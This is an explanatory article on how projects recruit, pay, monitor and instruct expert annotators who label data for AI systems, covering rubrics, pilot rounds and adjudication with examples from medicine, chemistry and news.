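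During the main work, 2% of the items were gold items. Annotators whose agreement fell below the threshold had to stop, retrain on the kinds of comment they found difficult and qualify again, and the team reviewed the affected batches. Two annotators labelled each comment, so each annotator labelled about 28,500 comments and saw about 570 gold items, or about 16 a week over the project's eight months. At that rate, a moderate decline in agreement could take weeks to show. If 2% of the items were gold, an expert who labelled 500 items in total would see ten gold items.

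The paper's agreement figures are slightly inconsistent. It reports that the two annotators agreed on 78.4% of comments, with a kappa of 0.73. Given the proportions of positive, neutral and negative labels in the finished dataset, 78.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. If 0.66 is the true value, agreement in the main work was barely above the admission threshold.

Alim and colleagues do not say whose labels the qualifying answers had to match. A threshold of this kind selects people who read comments the way the reference group does, whoever is in that group. That is defensible for sentiment, where the aim is to record how Bangla speakers understand a comment, but much riskier when the label is a matter of fact.

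Suppose 20 of 100 chatbot answers in a qualifying round are unsafe, but the physicians who wrote the reference labels treat only adults and missed the ten that endanger infants. Two people apply:

| | Paediatrician | Physician who treats adults |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged, of the 10 in the reference | 10 | 8 |
| Dangers to infants flagged, of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged, of 80 | 0 | 2 |
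| Labels that are actually right | 100% | 86% |
| Kappa with the reference labels | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.65 | Rejected | Admitted |

A higher threshold would not help, since the paediatrician already fails the current one. The project could have someone read the reasons that narrowly failing applicants gave for their answers, or test applicants on cases whose answers do not depend on a panel's opinion, such as skin lesions with a biopsy result.

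### Scale AI's "Bulba Experts"

Scale AI, one of the largest companies selling labelled data, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" that was supposed to provide specialists to train Google's AI systems. In 2025 the magazine *Inc.* reported on internal documents from the programme. According to Landymore's summary of the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents define spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

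A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told *Inc.* that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled Scale AI assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Many spammers still got paid, and some of those who lost access came back by using a VPN to hide their location. Some internal memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes honest experts in those countries, and spammers can evade it with a VPN.

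Scale AI's spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed the company had "clear safeguards in place" to remove spam before customers received anything. Both accounts could be partly true, because a lot of spam can arrive without reaching the customer. But the former manager said there were too few people to track the spammers down, so it is doubtful that the safeguards caught nearly all of it. Checking degrees at the start would have cost much less than finding bad work later.

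### Items outside an annotator's field

Even a well-qualified annotator will sometimes get an item outside their field. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, employs people to rate the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini. It used to instruct raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024 it told them to stop skipping these tasks, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Raters had to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialised cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously skip.

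Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It added that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. The point about style is reasonable, since someone who knows no cardiology can tell whether an answer is clear. The argument about aggregate ratings is weaker, because averaging does not remove untrained raters' shared preference for fluent answers.

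Google could prevent most of the damage by using the notes to discard these raters' judgements of accuracy and keep their judgements of style. It can't separate the two if each answer gets a single overall score.

The problem goes beyond one contractor. In a survey of 160 US data workers in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly got tasks they were not adequately trained for. A union ran the survey, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Few respondents can have been highly paid specialists, since their median pay was $15 an hour.

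The right to decline an item is also of little use if annotators lose money by declining. Under per-item pay, an annotator who reads a cardiology case for five minutes before realising that it needs a cardiologist earns nothing for that time unless they guess at a label. Paying for reading time removes that temptation.

### What pay rewards

Specialists can earn $150 an hour or more for AI training work, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). How a project calculates pay can matter as much as the amount.

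Paying annotators per item rewards speed. Suppose a project pays $25 per label, and a physician spends 15 minutes on each one, including five minutes looking things up. The physician earns $100 an hour, but would earn $150 an hour without looking anything up.

An audit is a weak deterrent against skipping the lookup. If skipping it makes one label in ten wrong, and an auditor checks 5% of the labels and catches 40% of the errors, the auditor will catch on average one mistake per 500 labels made without the lookup. Each skipped lookup saves five minutes, worth about $8, so a fine would have to exceed $4,000 per caught mistake to make skipping unprofitable. Most physicians care about more than money, but they shouldn't earn less for being careful.

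Hourly pay removes the reason to rush but gives people a reason to work slowly, so companies set time limits. A strict limit brings back the pressure to rush that comes with pay per item. Dzieza describes a retail expert whose target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half.

Bonuses for agreement have a worse effect, because they reward annotators for guessing what others will say. Suppose a paediatrician is certain that the constipation answer is unsafe, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the other physician will mark it safe. If a matching label earns $5, "safe" has an expected bonus of $4 and "unsafe" only $1, whatever the paediatrician's own opinion. Dismissing people for low agreement creates the same incentive, with more at stake.

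It is uncertain how strongly experts respond to these incentives, but paying for time, with a generous limit, seems the safest default. Bonuses should depend on labels that have been checked against evidence, not on labels that match. Some projects instead reward experts for writing questions that AI models fail, which causes other problems.

### Time limits and monitoring

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. It requires them to install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the software was meant to make sure contractors weren't cutting corners, and that the company had caught some using AI to rate AI outputs (Tangermann, *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*).

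Companies have good reasons to monitor annotators, since they pay by the hour for work done at home and sell human judgement. Without any record of the work, they cannot tell whether an expert spent eight hours on it or ten minutes using a chatbot.

Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers, reports that the monitoring software, Insightful, records everything people do on their computers. Mercor can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive, and workers who don't type for a few minutes get a message asking whether they have been working. Experts spend much of their time reading and thinking, so this measure counts some of their most valuable minutes as idle.

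Nearly every Mercor worker in the article said that demands grew while time limits and pay shrank. A television producer noticed that people who admitted to exceeding the target time on a difficult task were sometimes gone the next day. He began turning off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and he kept working for free when he ran over the limit, so the software recorded less time than he had worked. If a company bases its next targets on such records, they will be too short as well.

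The monitoring also misses some of the cheating it is supposed to prevent. When the retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours, she switched Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help with her prompt. She then had another chatbot make the text sound more human. This is only one case, but it suggests that tight time limits can push people towards AI. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

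Workers also complain that they do not know how companies judge them. On the platform run by Surge AI, another data company, people who lose their jobs often get no message and just see no tasks on their screen. This is unfair and bad for quality, because annotators cannot correct mistakes they are never told about.

Abrupt project endings cause similar trouble. In late 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 workers tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. The new project had no team leaders or help channel, and one worker said people were asking whether they had to repeat their assessments. Mercor's spokesperson said that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. That describes the contract fairly, but losing trained annotators and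 their help channel also weakens a project's quality control.

### AI-written labels

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that companies working for OpenAI have dismissed several contractors for submitting AI-written work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. Nobody outside these companies knows how common the practice is. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, but this leaves out anyone who went undetected.

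To detect AI use, reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. An internal document forbids them to use detection software because such software is "not reliable". Scale AI's supervisors, by contrast, were advised to use a detector called ZeroGPT.

When few texts are AI-written, many of the texts that even a fairly accurate detector flags will be human-written. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, and the detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest. It then flags 40 AI-written texts and 19 human ones, so about a third of the flagged texts are honest work. At that 2% rate, an annotator who writes 50 texts without AI has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

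The document sensibly tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. In this example, someone who used AI for all 50 texts would get about 40 flags, and an honest annotator would get about one. But a detector or reviewer that mistakes one person's ordinary style for AI will probably do so repeatedly, and those mistakes will look like a pattern of AI use.

The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because cheats could use the explanation to avoid detection. Honest annotators then have no way to defend themselves. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes Scale AI files that listed some workers as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". A company could keep its detection methods secret and still show annotators the disputed work, ask them to explain their reasoning on a call, and have a second reviewer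 decide.

Checks based on writing style can't detect chatbot use when an expert submits only a label, such as "safe". One option is to plant gold items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. If an honest expert would make the chatbot's mistake on 20% of such items, the chance of making it on seven or more out of ten is below one in 1,000, assuming the expert's mistakes are independent. However, an expert who tends to make the same mistakes as chatbots could fail the test without using one. The project also has to replace the items as models improve.

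AI-written labels are harmful even when the AI is more accurate than the experts. Suppose five experts are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, while a chatbot is right 90% of the time. Some of the five secretly submit the chatbot's answer:

| Annotators who submit the chatbot's answer | Majority vote is right | Average agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 74.5% |
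| One | 97.8% | 75.9% |
| Two | 95.8% | 79.1% |
| Three | 90.0% | 84.3% |

If one of the five annotators copies the chatbot's answer, the majority vote becomes slightly more accurate, because the chatbot is more accurate than the expert it replaces. Once three copy it, the chatbot's answer wins whatever the other two experts choose. Agreement rises as more people copy, so the labels look more reliable as they get worse. A project that admits or pays annotators by how often they agree with each other would favour those who copy.

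The damage is greatest when the labels are used to test the chatbot that produced them. The chatbot would get a perfect score because its wrong answers would also be in the answer key and so be marked correct.

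## Written standards and rubrics

Even well-chosen experts need a shared written standard that defines labels such as "unsafe" and gives a procedure for applying them. In the study of surgical images, better instructions improved the labels more than in-house review did. But experts often cannot state the rules they follow. A paediatrician asked what makes an answer unsafe may say "anything that could harm the child", which is too vague to help anyone else decide.

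### Interviewing experts about real cases

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a method that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, developed over several hundred hours of interviews. It adapts cognitive task analysis, which psychologists use to study how skilled people make decisions. The interviewer shows an expert real AI answers and asks about the reasons for each verdict. For the constipation answer, the interview might go like this:

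- Which details decided it? The paediatrician points to the word "water" and to the missing age.
- How does it compare with a similar answer? One that asked the child's age before suggesting anything would be safe.
- What would have changed the verdict? If the user had said the child was six, water would be fine.

The last question is especially useful because it turns a verdict into a rule with a condition. Even a physician who treats only adults can apply the rule "Advice to give water is unsafe unless the answer limits it to children over six months."

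The interviewers then compare several experts' reasons and keep the ones that recur. A small group drafts the criteria from the transcripts and gives each criterion a rating scale and a space for the annotator's reasons.

Experts may prefer answering questions to editing a draft. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two experts tried three ways of revising instructions for an AI annotator, and both rated answering questions 7 out of 7 for overall liking. This is only two people's preference, and it does not show that answering questions produced better instructions.

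### One criterion through two revisions

Suppose a project drafts a criterion about urgency and several physicians try it on a few chatbot answers:

| Version | Wording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The answer advises appropriately on urgency. | One answer ends "see a doctor if it doesn't improve". One physician finds this appropriate and another finds it too vague. |
| First revision | The answer lists warning signs and says how soon to get care. | An answer about a baby with green vomit says to go to hospital now but lists no signs, so it fails. An answer about how laxatives work also fails, although nobody is ill. |
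| Second revision | The answer names at least two specific warning signs and says how soon to get care if they appear. Exception: if the user already describes an emergency, the answer only has to begin by telling them to get emergency care now. Not applicable: the question is not about anyone's current symptoms. | "At least two" is an arbitrary threshold, and the two signs may not be the important ones. |

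The project should leave criteria marked "not applicable" out of the score. Counting them as passes or failures would reward or penalise the laxative answer for criteria that don't apply to it.

The second revision would still pass an answer that sends every constipated child to hospital. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, addresses this by including, among its 73 general criteria, separate checks for whether the advice is urgent enough and whether it avoids alarm over minor symptoms.

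Some rules apply to every criterion, so a project can state them once. The instructions in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) require positive evidence that an answer meets a criterion. They also require the answer to meet every mandatory condition in the criterion. Without such rules, each annotator has to decide alone how to grade an answer that only hints at the right advice.

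### A full standard from chemistry

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FREA*, had two chemists judge whether proposed chemical reactions were feasible, given only the starting materials and the products. A feasible proposal must list every substantial ingredient, but it can leave out routine substances such as solvents and catalysts. The ingredients must also, under some reasonable conditions, give a product that a chemist could isolate. Borderline cases depend on the substance's role, so a proposal may omit methanol when it serves as a solvent but not when it supplies part of the product.

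The chemists took each proposal through six checks in a fixed order:

1. Can every listed ingredient exist?
2. Can the products exist as drawn?
3. Can these ingredients give these products at all?
4. Can the reaction succeed despite competing reactions?
5. Can it give the specified arrangement of atoms?
6. Can it happen in one operation?

Chemists made the checks in a fixed order, and a failure at any of the first three ended the process. Without a fixed order, two chemists who both rejected a proposal might have recorded different reasons, because a missing ingredient could be described either as an omission or as a reaction with no possible mechanism. Chemists could also choose "uncertain", but only with a written explanation, and a chemist who leaned towards one label had to record it.

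The standard also determines what the labels mean. Of 93 reactions that had produced nothing in the laboratory, the chemists labelled 79 feasible. This follows from the definition, because a reaction that fails under one set of conditions may work under another. Someone who reads "feasible" as "known to work" would misuse the labels.

### Pilot rounds

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on an AI model from the information company Thomson Reuters, recommend a workflow for expert labelling:

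1. Screen the draft standard for common faults. They cite a review in which 77% of guidelines for human evaluation had at least one, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing edge case. An AI model can help to find these, but people should check for bias and ethical problems.
2. Have the annotators label a calibration batch independently. It should be varied and contain many edge cases.
3. Discuss the disagreements and update the standard. If two annotators are deadlocked, a neutral expert decides.
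4. Have the annotators label the full set independently.
5. Calculate agreement, then send only the disputed items back for discussion.

Experts label cases independently before discussing them because discussion can hide a vague standard. If a senior physician explains a case before anyone has labelled it, the others may adopt that interpretation, and no one finds out that they had read the criterion differently. Agreement figures collected after discussion also don't show how consistently the experts apply the standard on their own.

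Discussing only disputed items saves expert time. If two experts agree on 800 of 1,000 items, they have 200 to discuss. They would miss any errors they share among the other 800, so it is worth also discussing a random sample of those. Chen and colleagues recommend the workflow based on their experience and do not test it against an alternative.

The team should freeze the standard before the main round. Otherwise, early and late labels follow different rules, and the team may be tempted to adjust a criterion after seeing which models it favours. Goldfarb and colleagues also keep the standard fixed while they tune an AI judge to reproduce the experts' labels.

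Freezing a guideline too early can mean having to relabel the data. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators practised on a single recorded task before the project froze the guideline. They then labelled 120 tasks, and on one of the three questions they agreed only 65.0% of the time. The project had planned for this, so the annotators met, revised the guideline and relabelled all 120 tasks on that question. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was only 0.306. Yu and colleagues instead tried their draft on 50 proposals and amended it before chemists labelled the other 759.

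### When higher agreement misleads

Agreement between annotators usually rises after a standard is revised, but the revision may not be the reason. For *SciEval* (2026), a benchmark of school science materials, kappa rose from 0.227 to 0.724 after a calibration round. Both figures come from the same 29 lessons, so the annotators may have remembered their earlier decisions.

Relabelling only the disputed items inflates agreement even more directly. Suppose two annotators agree on 70 of 100 yes-or-no items and relabel the other 30 by tossing coins. They will match on about 15 of those, so agreement rises to 85% although neither has learned anything. *MindTailor* (2026), which tested AI emotional support, refined its criteria and then had evaluators rescore the 40% of items with the most disagreement. In most cases, only the evaluators whose scores were furthest from the others rescored an item.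 The final reliability of 0.645 is for the average of five evaluators' scores, which corresponds to only about 0.27 for one evaluator.

A new rule can also raise agreement by changing what the labels measure. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), annotators judged whether an AI model had revised its position on principle or had capitulated to the user. Their agreement was below the project's threshold of 0.7, so the project made changes, including a rule to choose "capitulation" whenever the reason was ambiguous. Kappa then reached 0.74 for one model and 0.72 for another.

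Suppose 30 of 100 replies are clearly principled, 30 are clearly capitulation and 40 are ambiguous. If two annotators guess on the ambiguous ones, they agree on about 80 replies and each call about half principled. Under the new rule, which labels ambiguous replies as capitulation, they agree on all 100 and call only 30% principled. The paper describes its rule as conservative but calls the resulting rate of principled replies an upper bound. It looks more like a lower bound, because defaulting to capitulation pushes the rate down.

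The best way to test a standard is to have people who did not help write it use it to label items they have not seen. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) advises a second round with the same experts, but they may be relying on what they discussed in the first. *ShiJianBench* (2026), which evaluates AI investment advisers, had two new annotators label 30 conversations using the finished guideline. Their agreement was 0.9 on logic and 0.78 on realism.

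### Forum AI's standards for news

Goldfarb and colleagues first applied their method to AI answers about news. Senior practitioners from journalism, intelligence, law and other fields helped define the standards, and the project team chose panels with varied political and professional backgrounds. For each task, two other experts labelled new items independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. An AI judge labelled the same items.

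The paper measures the judge by its F1 score. For each label, F1 is twice the number of items that both the judge and the reference give that label, divided by the number the judge gives it plus the number the reference gives it. The figures below are averages of the F1 scores for all possible labels, weighted by how common each label is.

| Question | Agreement between two experts (alpha, 95% interval) | AI judge's F1 |
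|---|---|---|
| Which of six types of source is this? | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 |
| Is the outlet state-controlled? | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 |
| If not, which way does it lean? | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 |

The first result is fairly convincing. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from May, reports that revising the guidelines raised agreement on source types from 0.74 to 0.82 on the development items. Agreement on new items was 0.83, so the gain seems to have carried over. The other three results are less certain, because their intervals extend well below the project's own minimum of 0.67.

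Those intervals also reflect only the choice of items, and with two experts per task, it is unclear how well another pair would agree. F1 does not subtract chance agreement, so the judge's higher numbers do not mean that it is more consistent than the experts. They show that the judge can follow the standard, but they do not test whether the standard is right. Forum AI sells evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that the method works.

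The paper also compares its judge with two AI coding agents that wrote their own rubrics. Forum AI's judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model cannot replace expert guidance. But the agents never received the experts' definition of a bad source, which includes all commercial and informal content, so the comparison mainly shows that they could not infer it.

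The method worked less well for facts. Wilde and colleagues report an alpha of only 0.39 on whether claims were true. The experts mostly agreed about the evidence but differed on how strictly to apply the standard. For example, the standard did not settle how much evidence is needed to show that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem.

### Two groups of physicians with the same rubrics

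*ClinConsensus* is a much larger test. Physicians wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of its 2,500 cases. Two separate groups applied the criteria to the same answers from 11 AI models on 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 pairs of decisions. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them still in training, and the second had 45 physicians who were more senior.

The paper measures agreement by averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The average ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models, with a mean of 0.772. Since each group marked about half the criteria as met, this means the groups agreed on roughly 77% of decisions, for a kappa of about 0.54. They therefore still disagreed often despite the detailed criteria, perhaps partly because they differed in seniority.

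Many disputes were about whether implied advice counts. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, high blood pressure and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a sensible overview that recognised the warning signs, but left several specific instructions implicit. The two groups disagreed on most of the criteria for this answer, with an agreement score of 0.253, compared with 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case. The criteria were evidently clear enough for Grok's answer but left open how explicit Claude's had to be. A general rule that implied advice does not count would probably have resolved many of these disputes. It would not resolve everything, since most disagreement in HealthBench depended on how particular physicians judged particular cases.

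An AI judge based on GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average agreement of 0.759. But it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups. A judge with similar agreement can therefore still be much stricter than the experts, which matters if the score itself is the result.

In the project, physicians also answered 285 of the cases themselves, and a separate group marked their answers, which met only 34% of the criteria. The physicians may have written short answers or missed important points, but the criteria may also demand more than a good answer needs, and agreement between annotators can't show which explanation is right.

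### How a clear standard can be wrong

The criteria that annotators agree on most easily may not be the ones that matter. Any two chemists would get the same result if they counted the atoms on each side of a reaction, but Yu and colleagues found that this check can both overlook missing ingredients and flag proposals that are complete. In one proposal, the elements balanced even though the ingredient that should have supplied part of the product was missing. The second version of the urgency criterion has a similar flaw, because an answer can meet it by naming two minor warning signs while omitting the one that means a baby needs surgery.

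Weighting all criteria equally makes this worse. In *ClinConsensus*, omitting an emergency warning lowers an answer's score as much as omitting a disclaimer. Models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria on the medical content of the case. The paper leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

Splitting a judgement into parts can also miss how the parts interact. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about back pain, and an answer recommends the usual dose of ibuprofen, tells them to keep taking warfarin and lists warning signs. The answer might meet a separate criterion for each of these, but taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. A project can write criteria for known combinations, as Yu and colleagues do with their check for competing reactions. It can also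 ask annotators for an overall verdict before they go through the criteria. An answer that meets every criterion but gets a poor overall verdict should then be reviewed again.

A standard may turn one side of a dispute into a rule. *NewsBench* counts Al Jazeera as state-controlled but not the BBC, and it fails a model on neutrality for refusing to argue a political position on request. Experts who disagree with these choices still have to apply them, so agreement between labellers can be high even if many experts in the field would object. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about such rules, but the full decision charts are proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine them all. *ClinConsensus* gives Chinese guidelines priority over foreign ones, which makes sense for patients in China, but a developer elsewhere could mistake a difference between guidelines for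 a medical error.

Experts may also follow a written standard when their own judgement is better. Under the *NewsBench* standard, fact-checkers had to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and mark ambiguous claims true. A senior fact-checker later reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had passed and the AI judge had flagged. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Some of these labels were probably oversights, but in other cases an expert may have had doubts and marked the claim true because the rule required it.

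### Rules compared with unaided judgement

The main reply to these objections comes from research on mechanical prediction, the use of a fixed rule instead of judgement to combine facts. Goldfarb and colleagues cite work, starting with the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, that found simple rules often predict better than experts using unstructured judgement. One reason is that a rule gives the same result every time, while the surgeons in the earlier survey often changed their answers when they saw the same case again. A flawed rubric may therefore still produce better labels than experts working without one.

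This research supports rubrics only in part. Researchers could test the rules' predictions against later outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered, and discard rules that did badly, but no later event shows whether a news answer was neutral. Many of the successful rules also came from statistics on past outcomes, whereas a rubric usually comes from experts' opinions. A rubric makes only the final scoring mechanical, since a physician still has to judge whether a warning sign is specific enough.

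Rules also fail on cases their writers did not foresee. In Meehl's well-known example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. Experts need a way to report such cases, but if they can override the standard whenever they like, their labels become inconsistent again.

One solution is for each expert to record both the label the standard requires and the label they would have given without it, with a reason if the two differ. The project scores models on the first label and reviews the differences. If several physicians object to the same criterion for the same reason, the project should revise that criterion in the next version of the standard and relabel the affected items.

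## Adjudication

Even a good written standard leaves some items in dispute. In adjudication, a reviewer or panel decides these items after seeing the earlier labels and the reasons for them. Seeing the reasons is the main advantage over voting. If only one of three physicians marks the constipation answer unsafe but cites the rule about infants and water, an adjudicator can check the rule and overrule the majority.

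### A senior expert decides alone

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, needed reference answers to 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The questions asked, for example, which treatments a patient had received or whether the patient qualified for a new one, and the evidence could be spread over dozens of documents. Two oncologists answered each question separately. When they differed, a senior haematologist took over:

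1. The haematologist opened the same patient record and ignored documents dated after the question's cutoff.
2. A screen showed both answers side by side, with the oncologists' comments and the documents they had selected as evidence.
3. The haematologist adopted one answer or wrote a new one. If one oncologist had abstained, the haematologist checked the other's answer instead of accepting it automatically.
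4. The haematologist recorded the final answer and the type of disagreement.

The project dropped a question as undecidable if both oncologists abstained, which happened 29 times, or if the haematologist abstained, which happened twice. The oncologists agreed on 326 of the other questions, and the haematologist decided 143:

| Type of disagreement | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|
| Same answer in different words or formats | 39.2% |
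| A mistake or omission that would not change a clinical decision | 36.4% |
| Different conclusions that would change the patient's care | 8.4% |
| Question or record open to more than one reading | 7.0% |
| One oncologist abstained | 5.6% |
| Both right, but at different levels of detail | 3.5% |

Over 40% of these disputes were only about wording or detail, and a stricter answer form might have prevented many of them. Only 12 of the 143 would have changed the patient's care. If project staff record the type of each disagreement, they can tell whether to rewrite a question or retrain an annotator.

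The weakness of this form is that it depends entirely on one person. The haematologist who adjudicated had also drafted the questions, and no second expert reviewed the decisions. When an AI system later gave 115 answers that differed from the reference, the haematologist concluded that the system was right and the reference wrong in 11 of them. This comparison could not reveal any mistakes that the system shared with the reference.

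Some projects give the third person less power. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a study of portable cameras for photographing the retina, two ophthalmologists graded each image without seeing each other's grades. If they differed on whether disease was present, a third also graded the image, and the study used the median grade. If the third grade was the most severe, the result was therefore the higher of the first two. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study from Egypt, one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience decided whenever three graders were not unanimous.

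### Experts exchange reasons in rounds

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina. Specialists grade it from photographs of the retina as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Moderate or worse disease is usually called referable, because the patient should see an eye doctor.

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, compared an AI system with the people who grade images for Thailand's national screening programme. Two retina specialists supplied the reference grades for disputed images:

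1. Each specialist graded the image alone.
2. If their grades differed, they took turns revising them. Each could see their own previous grade, the other's grade and any comments.
3. They stopped when they agreed or when each had graded the image three times.
4. If they still disagreed, a separate senior specialist decided independently.

This procedure has no undecidable category because the senior specialist always gives a grade. The study had already excluded photographs that either the AI system or the human grader marked as too poor to judge. A record of every grade and comment from the rounds can also show who changed their mind and which argument persuaded them.

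*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes a similar procedure with panels of three radiologists. In each round, the radiologists labelled the image and commented in a random order, without knowing who the others were. They stopped once they agreed on every finding and its details, or after two rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. Each image could thus take up to nine readings. One panel had up to three further rounds to show what more discussion would change. The final vote gives every image a label, but it reintroduces the weaknesses of majority voting for the hardest images. It would be more honest to mark the findings still in dispute as unresolved.

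### A panel meets

When a panel meets, each member should first label the item alone. The members then look at the item and all the labels together, explain their reasons and discuss the item until they agree. Someone records the final label, the argument that settled it and any remaining objection. If the panel cannot agree within a set time, the project can look for a missing fact, keep both labels or drop the item.

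Meetings suit disputes about small visual details, because one specialist can point to a spot that the others overlooked, but several busy specialists have to be free at the same time. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested whether they need to meet. Five panels of three retina specialists adjudicated the same images. One panel met in person and four used an online tool. The remote panels' grades closely matched the in-person panel's, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. Two of the remote panels also used a rubric that covered individual features of the disease, and reached agreement in fewer rounds. Remote rounds therefore seem to give much the same grades as a meeting, though their agreement does not show that either set of grades is right.

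### Anchoring and deference to rank

An adjudicator who reads the earlier labels first may anchor on them, starting from someone else's answer and adjusting it too little. A physician who has just read "safe, ordinary constipation advice" may skim past the word "baby", as the first annotator did. An adjudicator who sees two earlier answers can also mistake them for the only options. The haematologist in the myeloma study could write a new answer, but saw both oncologists' answers first.

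Deference to rank is another problem in both rounds and meetings. By the earlier voting formula, the majority vote of three independent specialists who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. If the two junior members always defer to the senior one, the panel is right only 80% of the time, even though its final labels are unanimous. Hiding names, as the radiography study did, should remove much of this pressure. In a meeting, where names cannot be hidden, the most junior member can speak first.

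Adjudicators can best avoid anchoring by judging each item before they read the earlier labels. The adjudicator first sees only the item and records a label and a reason, which cannot be edited later. The adjudicator then reads the earlier labels and reasons and records a final label, explaining any change. This lets adjudicators benefit from other people's reasons and shows how often reading them changed the adjudicator's label.

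An adjudicator's change of mind does not prove anchoring, because the earlier annotator may have been right. A project could measure how easily adjudicators defer to earlier annotators by attaching plausible but wrong comments to a few items with known answers and counting how often adjudicators accept them.

### Voting and adjudication in eye disease

In the late 2010s, researchers generally accepted that discussion to full consensus gives the best reference labels for retinal images, but few had compared it with other methods. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) did so in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. A majority vote of ophthalmologists caught 83.8% of the cases that retina specialists had adjudicated to a consensus grade of moderate or worse. The most common cause of differences between majority and adjudicated grades, accounting for 36% of them, was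 a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Discussion can fix this kind of error because one specialist who has seen the bulge can show it to two who overlooked it, instead of being outvoted by them.

The 83.8% does not isolate the effect of discussion, because the voters were general ophthalmologists and the adjudicators were retina specialists. Part of the gap probably comes from their difference in training. The comparison also treats the adjudicated grade as correct by definition.

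Retina specialists working alone miss cases too, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, found. Five of them independently graded 300 photographs, and the reference label was whatever more than half of them chose. For referable retinopathy, their 1,500 gradings compare with the reference as follows:

| | Specialist found none | Specialist found it | Missing |
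|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: absent** | 1,269 | 6 | 0 |
| **Reference: present** | 45 | 178 | 2 |

The gradings matched the reference 96.5% of the time, but the specialists missed referable disease in 45 of the 225 gradings where it was present, or 20%. Most of the agreement comes from eyes without referable disease, and a grader who marked every photograph healthy would have matched the reference 85% of the time.

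The reference that Li and colleagues call an expert consensus is a majority vote with no discussion. Each specialist's own grade counted towards the reference, so their agreement with it looks better than it would with an independent one. If three of the five specialists missed the disease in a photograph, the reference label became "absent" and the two who had seen it were counted as wrong. This happened on at most three photographs, because only six gradings found disease where the reference had none. If all five misjudged a photograph, the table would count their gradings as correct.

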